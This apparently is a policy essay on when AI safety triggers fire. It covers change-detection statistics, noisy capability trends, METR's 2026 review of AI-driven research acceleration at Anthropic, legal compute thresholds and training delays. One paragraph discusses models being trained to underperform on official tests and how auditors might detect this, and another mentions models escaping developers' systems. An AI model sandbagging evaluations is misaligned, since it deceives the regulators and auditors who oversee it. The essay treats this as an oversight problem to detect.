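All of these designs require measuring speed, which is harder than measuring level because speed is the difference between readings, and random errors in each reading can easily hide a small change in that difference. Statisticians have studied the general problem for decades as quickest change detection, in which readings arrive one at a time and the process that produces them changes at an unknown moment. An alarm raised at the first high reading will often be false, but waiting for certainty delays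 the response to a real change.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how small a change these methods can find. At reading 500, the average of a series rose by a tenth of the standard deviation (the typical size of the random scatter), which is too little to see by looking at the readings. A running-score method detected the change 60 readings later. Halving the alarm threshold would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

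E. S. Page published the running-score method, called cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. Earlier factory quality charts compared each reading with a limit without using earlier ones, so they were poor at finding small, lasting shifts. In Page's method, a reading raises the score if it fits the new state better than the old one, and lowers it if it fits the old state better. The score never goes below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold.

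Suppose an index of AI ability has been gaining 1.25 points a month and its pace doubles to 2.5. Suppose also that the monthly gains scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, independently from one month to the next. This noise figure is an assumption, made for the sake of the arithmetic. The monthly update is then

new score = old score + 0.56 × (this month's gain − 1.875), or zero if that is negative.

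The 1.875 is halfway between the two speeds, so any larger gain is evidence of the new, faster one. The 0.56 is the change in speed divided by the square of the standard deviation. It makes the score the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the recent gains are at the new speed than at the old one.

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how long such an alarm takes. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain, he judged each method by its average delay in the worst case, whenever the change came and whatever the readings had looked like before it. He proved that Page's method is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare, and that its delay is roughly

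mean delay ≈ log(tolerated time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation.

The information per observation is the average amount that one reading adds to the score after the change, here 1.25² ÷ (2 × 1.5²), or about 0.35 a month. If the planner will accept one false alarm in ten years, the tolerated time between false alarms is 120 months, and the natural logarithm of 120 is 4.8. At 0.35 a month, the score takes about 14 months to reach 4.8.

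Fourteen months is longer than the planner has to wait. A threshold of 4.8 guarantees at least ten years between false alarms, but on a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, the real gap is about 70 years. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the error in Lorden's formula, which shrinks only in proportion to one over the logarithm of the tolerated time. That logarithm is only 4.8 here, so the error may be large. A threshold of 2.9 gives the planner's one false alarm in ten years, with a mean delay of about eight months. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that Moustakides proved in 1986 that no method beats Page's on Lorden's measure once the threshold is tuned in this way. So eight months is about the limit on these assumptions, and only better data would shorten it.

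| Case | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 months | 8 months |
| One false alarm every two years | 9 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Noise halved, to 0.75 points | 3 months | 3 months |
| Noise doubled, to 3 points | 55 months | 20 months |
| Pace triples instead of doubling | 3 months | 3 months |
| Pace rises by half instead of doubling | 55 months | 20 months |

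Tolerating five times as many false alarms cuts the tuned delay by less than half. Noise and the size of the change affect it far more. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), which applies the same theory to markets, concludes more generally that faint changes take a long time to detect. This is a problem for AI policy because a faint change can still do damage. If growth speeds up by half, every lead time shrinks by a third, and on these figures a planner would typically not know about the speed-up for well over a year.

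If the time horizon is as noisy, relative to its growth, as the index, the trend alarm would also take about eight months to go off in the earlier example. In that example, models can do ten-hour jobs when the doubling time falls from four months to two. They pass the new safe trigger of 20 hours after two months and the old trigger of 57 hours after five, and they reach the 160-hour hazard after eight, about when the alarm goes off. For the alarm to go off by the time models reached 20 hours, the speed-up would have had to start when they could do jobs of only an hour and a quarter.

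A trend alarm is therefore a poor safeguard for a response that takes months. Assuming a fast doubling time from the start protects the company better. The alarm is more useful for work that takes years, because a company eight months into a three-year security programme can still spend more on it, drop parts of it or slow its own training.

The same noise affects a cap. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at two points a month and judges companies on six-month averages. An index whose true growth is 1.25 points a month would exceed the limit by chance in about one half-year out of nine, and one whose true growth is 2.5 would stay under it in about one out of five.

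These delays are measured in readings, so how long they last depends on how often readings arrive. Xie and colleagues point out that 60 readings take two months if someone samples daily and one second if a sensor samples 60 times a second. Readings of AI ability are infrequent because a new one usually needs a new model. Watching several indices at once would help if their errors were independent, but the same few models affect all of them.

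### How steady have AI trends been?

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests whether the trend has already changed. It uses four measures: Epoch AI's own index combining many tests, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, meaning steady progress, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, added one more data point and repeated. A curve that merely follows noise in the past data does badly on this check.

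Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, a pair of straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained models to work under such tight constraints, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

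Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The study still gives good grounds for setting off a trend alarm, which only needs evidence that the trend has changed, but it is much less help with a recalculated trigger, which needs a number for d.

The study appeared in April 2026, about a year and a half after the first reasoning models. Others had noticed the speed-up sooner, but confirming it took time. METR's original 2025 report mentioned that growth might have quickened in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* calls the idea "pretty speculative" at that stage because it rested on six data points. The post treats METR's January 2026 update as the confirmation, which came at least a year after the change began.

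In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured at an 80% success rate and since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. In May AISI said it could not tell whether their results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

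With a six-month response, revising the estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7 lowers the highest safe trigger from 59% of the hazard level to 41%. With a three-year response, it lowers the trigger from about 1/23 of the hazard level to about 1/200. The actual pace of progress changed much less in those three months than the estimate did. Most of the speed-up had already happened, and AISI's estimate was catching up with it.

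AISI also recalculated its February estimate leaving out each model in turn, and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range shows that the estimate didn't depend heavily on any one model. The check couldn't test whether the trend would continue, and the next two models were well above the trend.

### When the measured speed misleads

Saturated tests can make progress look slower or faster than it is. A score out of 100 flattens as models approach the top, so a trigger based on its growth rate would stop firing while abilities kept growing. A time horizon can instead overstate growth. AISI's longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, so its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 don't show where those models begin to fail. The upper end of AISI's estimate for each model is therefore very high, and a planner who relied on it would infer a burst of growth that may not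 have happened.

AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments), which may also distort its estimate of growth. In its tests on simulated networks, newer models gained more than older ones from a larger limit. If the same is true of the shorter tasks, the fixed limit holds back the newest models most and makes growth look slower than it is.

Changing the test tasks can also change the measured speed of progress. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which would have set off a trigger at 100 days. Testers can avoid this by running the older models on the new set and comparing speeds only within one set. The success rate also needs to be chosen in advance, since the 50% and 80% time horizons can follow different trends.

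With few data points, a single jump looks like a faster trend. In the index example, one release that raised the score by a little over seven points in a month would set off the tuned alarm by itself, even if growth then returned to its old pace. The alarm would still be useful, because the jump uses up part of the buffer. But the planner would need to correct for a jump only once, whereas a faster trend would require a permanently lower trigger.

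Frequent launches can be similarly misleading. A trend line fitted to record-breaking releases gives more weight to periods with many of them, so a company that ships small updates more often can appear to be improving faster. To check for this, Epoch AI also fitted its curves to daily values, using straight lines to fill in the days between releases, and its conclusions held up.

A trigger may track the speed of progress accurately but for the wrong ability. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have accelerated as much. A planner worried about cyberattacks can reasonably rely on a growth rate from cyber tasks, but a growth rate from coding tests could easily raise a false alarm about AI help with making a biological weapon,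 which depends partly on hands-on laboratory work.

Companies may also try to make progress look slow, particularly if a cap would reduce their computing power. The AI Futures Project expects that some might train models to underperform when officials test them. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning a model on the tested tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and by searching the company's research for signs of such training. Auditors would also need results from unreleased models, because a company could otherwise stay under the limit by holding back its best model.

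## What happened when Anthropic's speed threshold was tested?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research so much that it makes two years of progress in one. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders checked this threshold against the company's private data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains why the company watches for this. If AI does much of the work of building the next model, that model arrives sooner and does even more of the work on the one after, leaving less time each round to check that it is safe. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have security that can stop the world's best-resourced hackers and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar criterion for AI self-improvement.

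### The estimates before November

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used the models. In May, in the first outside check of that argument, METR (2026) replied that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

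Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the company's policy changes. Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed this threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that judgment. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speed-up had passed two. METR worked through the private figures and got 1.97 for one of the leading indicators.

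The public statement was accurate, since the factor of 1.97 is less than two, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's next two estimates were lower. In September, it did not report a sustained doubling in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and thezvi gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5. The estimate in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7. The pace of research probably didn't fall and then recover within a few months. More likely, the estimates changed because Anthropic used different measures and different sets of models.

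### How METR measured the speed-up

METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

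The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, describes it as drawing on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The index uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ)),

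where θ is the model's score and b is the difficulty of the task. A model whose score equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that scores a point higher succeeds 73% of the time. The method finds the scores and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so a model can get a score without taking every test.

METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic's models gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before it.

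Including unreleased models raised the estimate substantially, from the Haiku card's 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Outsiders who saw only the released models could not have calculated the 1.9 estimate.

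The threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, so METR also had to work out why the pace had increased. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It judged that other causes played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. The change began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which is consistent with AI being a cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

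If only AI's contribution counts towards the threshold, METR's estimated speed-up falls from 1.9x to about 1.7x, because METR attributed 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

Staff polls gave a much higher figure. Employees who answered with emoji on Slack, the company's chat system, estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since a person who prepares experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

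### Reasons to doubt the 1.9

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the redactions also mean that people outside the company have to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words, on whether the company should take costly precautions.

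The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models to include. A deeper problem is that the test results don't determine how far apart easy and hard tasks lie on the index's scale. If the method spreads the hard tasks further apart, the newest models gain more points for the same successes, and progress looks faster. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Nearly all of METR's other checks, such as leaving out certain models or benchmarks, gave about two.

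Toby Ord argued that the speed-up was only about 1.4 after allowing for the one-off jump that usually comes with a much larger training run, like the one that produced Claude Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted. METR does report that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check his claim.

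The baseline may have been unusually slow. METR compared the present pace with March 2024 to October 2025, and it acknowledges reasons to think Anthropic's early growth was low. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, which could mean Anthropic was partly catching up. The choice of baseline years alone can decide the result. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. A doubling threshold applied to the whole industry, with the two years before April 2024 as the baseline, would have been nearly met well before Anthropic's models sped up.

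The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and research that relies heavily on judgment may not have sped up as much. But METR also found signs that the index sometimes grows more slowly than real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not sped up much even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

METR's staff disagreed, but most of those on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

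### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

On the day METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment, compared the findings with Anthropic's policy. She judged that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had "already been crossed", as quoted by thezvi. The assessment team's companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more cautious, calling it plausible that the models of 15 July had already passed what METR called the early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models carried a low risk of catastrophe.

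McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then said in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expected from its next models. Anthropic mentioned no new measures in the filing, saying only that it was evaluating the implications.

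Anthropic therefore ended up agreeing with Cotra's reading, more than a year after the faster pace began. If METR is right that the July models may have passed the threshold, up to 16 weeks went by between the date the August report covers and METR's publication. That delay is understandable for a test, but Anthropic planned to have its strongest security in place by this point, and experts expect protection against the most capable states to take two to five years to build. If a company started this work only when it crossed the threshold, and progress continued at double speed, AI would advance by four to ten years' worth of progress at the old rate before the work was done.

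### When the interval is wider than the margin

In August, Anthropic was judging whether its speed-up was above or below two, and one indicator was at 1.97, which is 0.03 from the threshold. METR's interval is 1.3 wide, over 40 times that distance. If we treat the interval as describing how likely different values are, an estimate of 1.9 with that interval gives roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two.

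The same uncertainty affects every other estimate in the case. For illustration, the table gives each of them an interval with the same proportions as METR's, from 0.79 to 1.47 times the estimate.

| Estimate | Where it comes from | Interval in METR's proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Ord's reading of the test scores | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| 1.5 or more | Opus 5.5 system card | 1.2 to 2.2, at the minimum |
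| 1.7 | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| 1.9 | METR, November | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| 1.97 | Anthropic's private August figures | 1.6 to 2.9 |

All five intervals contain two, so the people who disputed the estimate disagreed less than it seemed. Whether the trigger has been met depends much more on how the rule treats uncertainty than on which estimate is used. A company that waits until the whole interval is above two would not act until its estimate reached about 2.5. One that acts when it can't rule out a doubling would start at about 1.4, so even Ord's sceptical figure would have been enough. A company that goes by its best estimate would act at exactly two, even though nobody can measure a difference of a few hundredths.

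Anthropic's rule could have specified in advance the index, the baseline years, whether unreleased models count, whether causes other than AI count, and which end of the interval to use. Most of those choices could change whether the threshold was met. When the rule leaves them open, the company that has to bear the burden of responding also chooses the measure after seeing the results.

Better data would narrow the interval only slowly, for the same reasons that any change in speed takes a long time to detect. It would also do little to settle the dispute over the scale, since more test results don't show how far apart the hard tasks are. The "can't rule out" rule suits this threshold best, at least for security work that takes years and that the company will need soon anyway.

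### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now. A waiting period doesn't require anyone to measure speed, and it acts directly on the feedback loop that worries people, because a new model can't immediately help build its successor.

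Making researchers wait before using new models would slow the loop less than the number of days suggests. Suppose AI help raised the pace of Anthropic's research steadily from its old rate in October 2025 to double that rate in October 2026. With a 90-day wait, researchers in October 2026 would have been using July's models, and the pace would have been about 1.75 times the old rate. With a 60-day wait it would have been 1.84 times, and with a 14-day wait 1.96 times. The effect would build up over time, since slower research also delays the next improvement in the tools, but a 14-day wait would make almost no difference.

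The stronger argument for the wait is that it gives testers time. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm that Astra had reached its Critical level, and METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be long enough for the first and possibly the second. Fourteen days would be too short for either, but long enough for METR to measure a model's time horizon, which it can do in one to two weeks.

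The wait would be hard to enforce. A company's use of a model in its own research leaves no public trace, so somebody inside would have to check. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, but thezvi objects that the developers who promised this, Anthropic and OpenAI, have not fully delivered it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks a determined company could game the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. Companies could exploit the definitions that the wait needs. For example, a developer that updates a model every few weeks could argue that none of the versions is new, and the same coding help can serve both safety and capability research.

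Amodei regards a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and critics could raise the same objection to a 90-day wait that China did not observe. He argues that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports tighter controls on chip exports to keep that lead. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei claims. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, and he sees no explanation of how Anthropic would realise that it could no longer build AI safely and had to stop.

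Only a law could impose the longer wait on every American developer, and President Trump has opposed calls for a slowdown. Even with a law, the wait would begin only once a model existed. A company can keep its researchers away from a new model for 90 days, but thieves who broke into its systems in the first week could use the model immediately.

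## Can a trigger act before the model exists?

Even a 90-day wait begins only when a company has finished a model, and by then there is something to steal. A planner who wants to act earlier needs a sign that appears before the model does, and training compute is the only good one, because a developer reserves the chips and pays for them in advance. Anyone who knows the order can estimate the total:

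training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

Suppose a company books 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second and the run achieves 35% of that, the total will be about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips' actual performance may differ somewhat, but probably not by enough to keep the run below 10^26. Nobody can estimate the model's hacking ability nearly as confidently before training starts.

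*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for rules based on training compute because more compute generally brings more ability, and so more risk. Regulators can also measure compute, learn the figure early and have outsiders check it. Large runs are so expensive that a high threshold wouldn't affect universities and small companies. But like the Frontier Model Forum, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to a notification, tests and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. An early sign is good enough for this purpose, because notifying a regulator about a model that turns out to be harmless wastes little.

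### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition lets the rule apply before training, which the Act's preamble justifies because developers allocate compute in advance. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 tell developers to estimate the total before they start the main pre-training run, so a company can't easily claim that it didn't expect the figure.

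A developer can continue the training run after notifying the European Commission, but notification makes it responsible for testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to have a safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission.

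President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the US Commerce Department to collect reports on current and planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Companies would have had to describe their security, say who held the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower.

The order also covered computing clusters able to do more than 10^20 FLOP per second. At full speed, such a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. Officials would have learned of the cluster even if its owner hadn't decided what to train. A draft rule from September 2024 would have required companies to report every quarter on anything they planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

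California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including the compute a developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. For each new model above the threshold, the developer must publish a report no later than the day of release. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

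A company falls under SB 53 as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so a newcomer's duties begin with training. OpenAI and Anthropic are already covered, and the law requires nothing new of them for another run until they release the model. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 and uses the same threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Business Standard points out that the state laws require transparency and accountability but do not limit how quickly models can improve themselves.

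### How much warning the rules give

How much warning a trigger gives depends on how long a company takes to get from a plan to a release, which companies rarely publish. Suppose it spends three months preparing the run, three months on pre-training (the main stage, in which the model learns from a vast body of text), and three months on fine-tuning and testing. These figures are assumptions, but they fit The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, in which Amodei described pre-training that can take months, followed by elaborate fine-tuning, internal tests and outside audits. Some models take longer, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023.

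| Rule | When the company must act | Warning before release | Warning before pre-training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of knowing the run will pass 10^25 FLOP | 5½ to 8½ months | 2½ to 5½ months |
| US order of 2023, under the draft rule (never in force) | At the next quarterly report | 6 to 9 months | 3 to 6 months |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | By the day of release | None | None |

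The longer EU figures apply if the company knows the size of the run when it plans it, and the shorter ones apply if it works out the size only when training starts. California's summaries of internal risk could also give the state some notice before release, though they need not cover a model that the company isn't yet using.

If the worry is what customers might do with a model, release is the right date to count back from. But the danger of theft, or of a model breaking out of its developer's systems, can begin before pre-training ends. The longest EU warning is 8½ months. That may be too short to build a new set of safeguards, which may take three to 20 months, and it is far too short to protect weights from the most capable states, which takes two to five years.

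An input trigger has an advantage over a level trigger because its lead time depends on how long it takes to produce a model. A faster doubling time doesn't shorten that lead time unless companies also train and release models faster. A regulator who wants more warning can set the threshold low enough for an earlier, smaller model to cross it. If effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a threshold at a tenth of the hazard level adds about ten months. Added to the EU's 8½ months, that gives about a year and a half before release, enough for all but the slowest new safeguards.

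Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require US companies to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they begin training it or using it internally. Such a rule would give about six months' warning before release on the schedule above, and companies would have to do the assessment while they could still change the run.

Companies treat compute mainly as a legal matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws such as the AI Act, depends on the legal compute thresholds, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not. This makes sense for a company, which can test its own models, but a regulator can't test a model that nobody has told it about.

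### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

Better algorithms steadily shrink the buffer that a fixed threshold leaves. Suppose a model built with 2024 methods needed 10^26 FLOP to become dangerous, and a legislator set the threshold at 10^25 to leave a tenfold buffer. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, the compute needed would fall to a ninth of that amount in two years. The table also covers both ends of their range.

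| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute needed for the same ability after two years | Time until a dangerous model can stay under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3x | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

On the central estimate, the buffer is almost gone after two years. The leading companies would still cross the threshold, because they use more compute each year. A model that had the ability but stayed below the threshold would probably come from a smaller developer, after the leaders had already reached that ability. By then the world would know that the ability existed, but the smaller developer might have weaker safeguards or publish the weights.

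The AI Act's compute threshold is hard to update because its two purposes require opposite changes. To keep covering models of the same ability after two years, it would have to fall ninefold, from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24. To keep covering only the largest models, whose training compute grows about fivefold a year, it would have to rise 25-fold, to 2.5 × 10^26. The Act lets the Commission change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, but a low threshold for notification and a higher one for expensive duties would work better.

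Anthropic's proposed federal rules, published alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would limit the burden in another way, by applying only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial test protects small firms from a compute threshold that would otherwise cover more of them each year. But it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model, and better algorithms make that case more likely.

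Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and ability further. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had used a smaller pre-training run and put more effort into post-training. A trigger set at GPT-4.5's compute would have fired for GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary. But METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's recent speed-up.

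Both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a developer can add it in rounds, long after the first plan. Suppose a company plans a pre-training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and notifies nobody. If it later decides to add 30% in reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^25, but by then the model exists and staff may already be using it. The company then meets the trigger too late to give notice before training.

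Training thresholds don't count the compute used to run a model. A reasoning model usually does better if it can work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) that on some tasks, using ten to 100 times as much compute on each answer could make up for about a tenfold cut in training compute. An attacker with a large budget might therefore get the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations from one trained with just under 10^25.

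Developers can also get around a compute trigger through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a small part of the compute. The EU counts the compute used to generate this training data, but producing the answers usually takes far less than training the large model did. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some distilled models directly, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Anthropic's proposal would have companies report attempts to distil their models without permission, which could alert officials to a copy that used too little training compute to set off a trigger.

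Compute is therefore still a good early sign that a leading company is about to train its largest model yet. It predicts that model's abilities poorly, and it is becoming a worse guide to what smaller developers can do. Those limits matter less if the trigger leads to a notification than if it leads to a ban.

### Holding a run until the safeguards are ready

A notification leaves the developer free to carry on while it prepares. A gate on training stops the run from starting until the developer has finished specified safety work. This removes the problem of a late trigger, since a slow response postpones the danger by the same amount. The start date is

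start of training = the later of the planned date and the date the safeguards are ready.

If a company can't start a training run until its safety work is done, and that work begins three months before the planned start but takes four and a half months, the run starts six weeks late. The company can leave enough time without guessing how fast AI will improve, but it has to decide which safeguards a model will need before anyone has seen what the model can do.

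Anthropic set such a condition on its next model in the autumn of 2026, before pre-training began. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend) and security (chiefly protecting the model's weights) than it had at the time, so it moved pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

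In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes how the company used the time. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It is also assessing whether significant new algorithms would make a model harder to monitor before it uses them in training.

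These steps make sense before a model exists, because training creates the weights that a thief would want. But six weeks is short compared with the years it would take to protect those weights from the most capable states. The gate ensures that some safeguards are in place before training, but it can't by itself ensure that they are strong enough.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the delay will do very little to slow the arrival of dangerous abilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he uses the group's model to estimate a median slowdown of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can start later with better methods. By contrast, he estimates that the 14-day wait before using a new model in research, if Anthropic kept it up, would push back the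 full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

Lifland's estimate is a good answer to anyone who calls the delay a slowdown. It is a weaker objection to the delay as a gate, because a gate is meant to have the safeguards ready before the model, whenever the model comes. The two to three days matter if rivals use the time to catch up. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up between a tenth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies.

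Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing. The disclosure is decent evidence that Anthropic did move a date, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, as the commentary concedes, but it doesn't show that the safety work met any particular standard. Others could rely on a gate only if the company published its conditions and an outside evaluator confirmed that the company had met them before training began.

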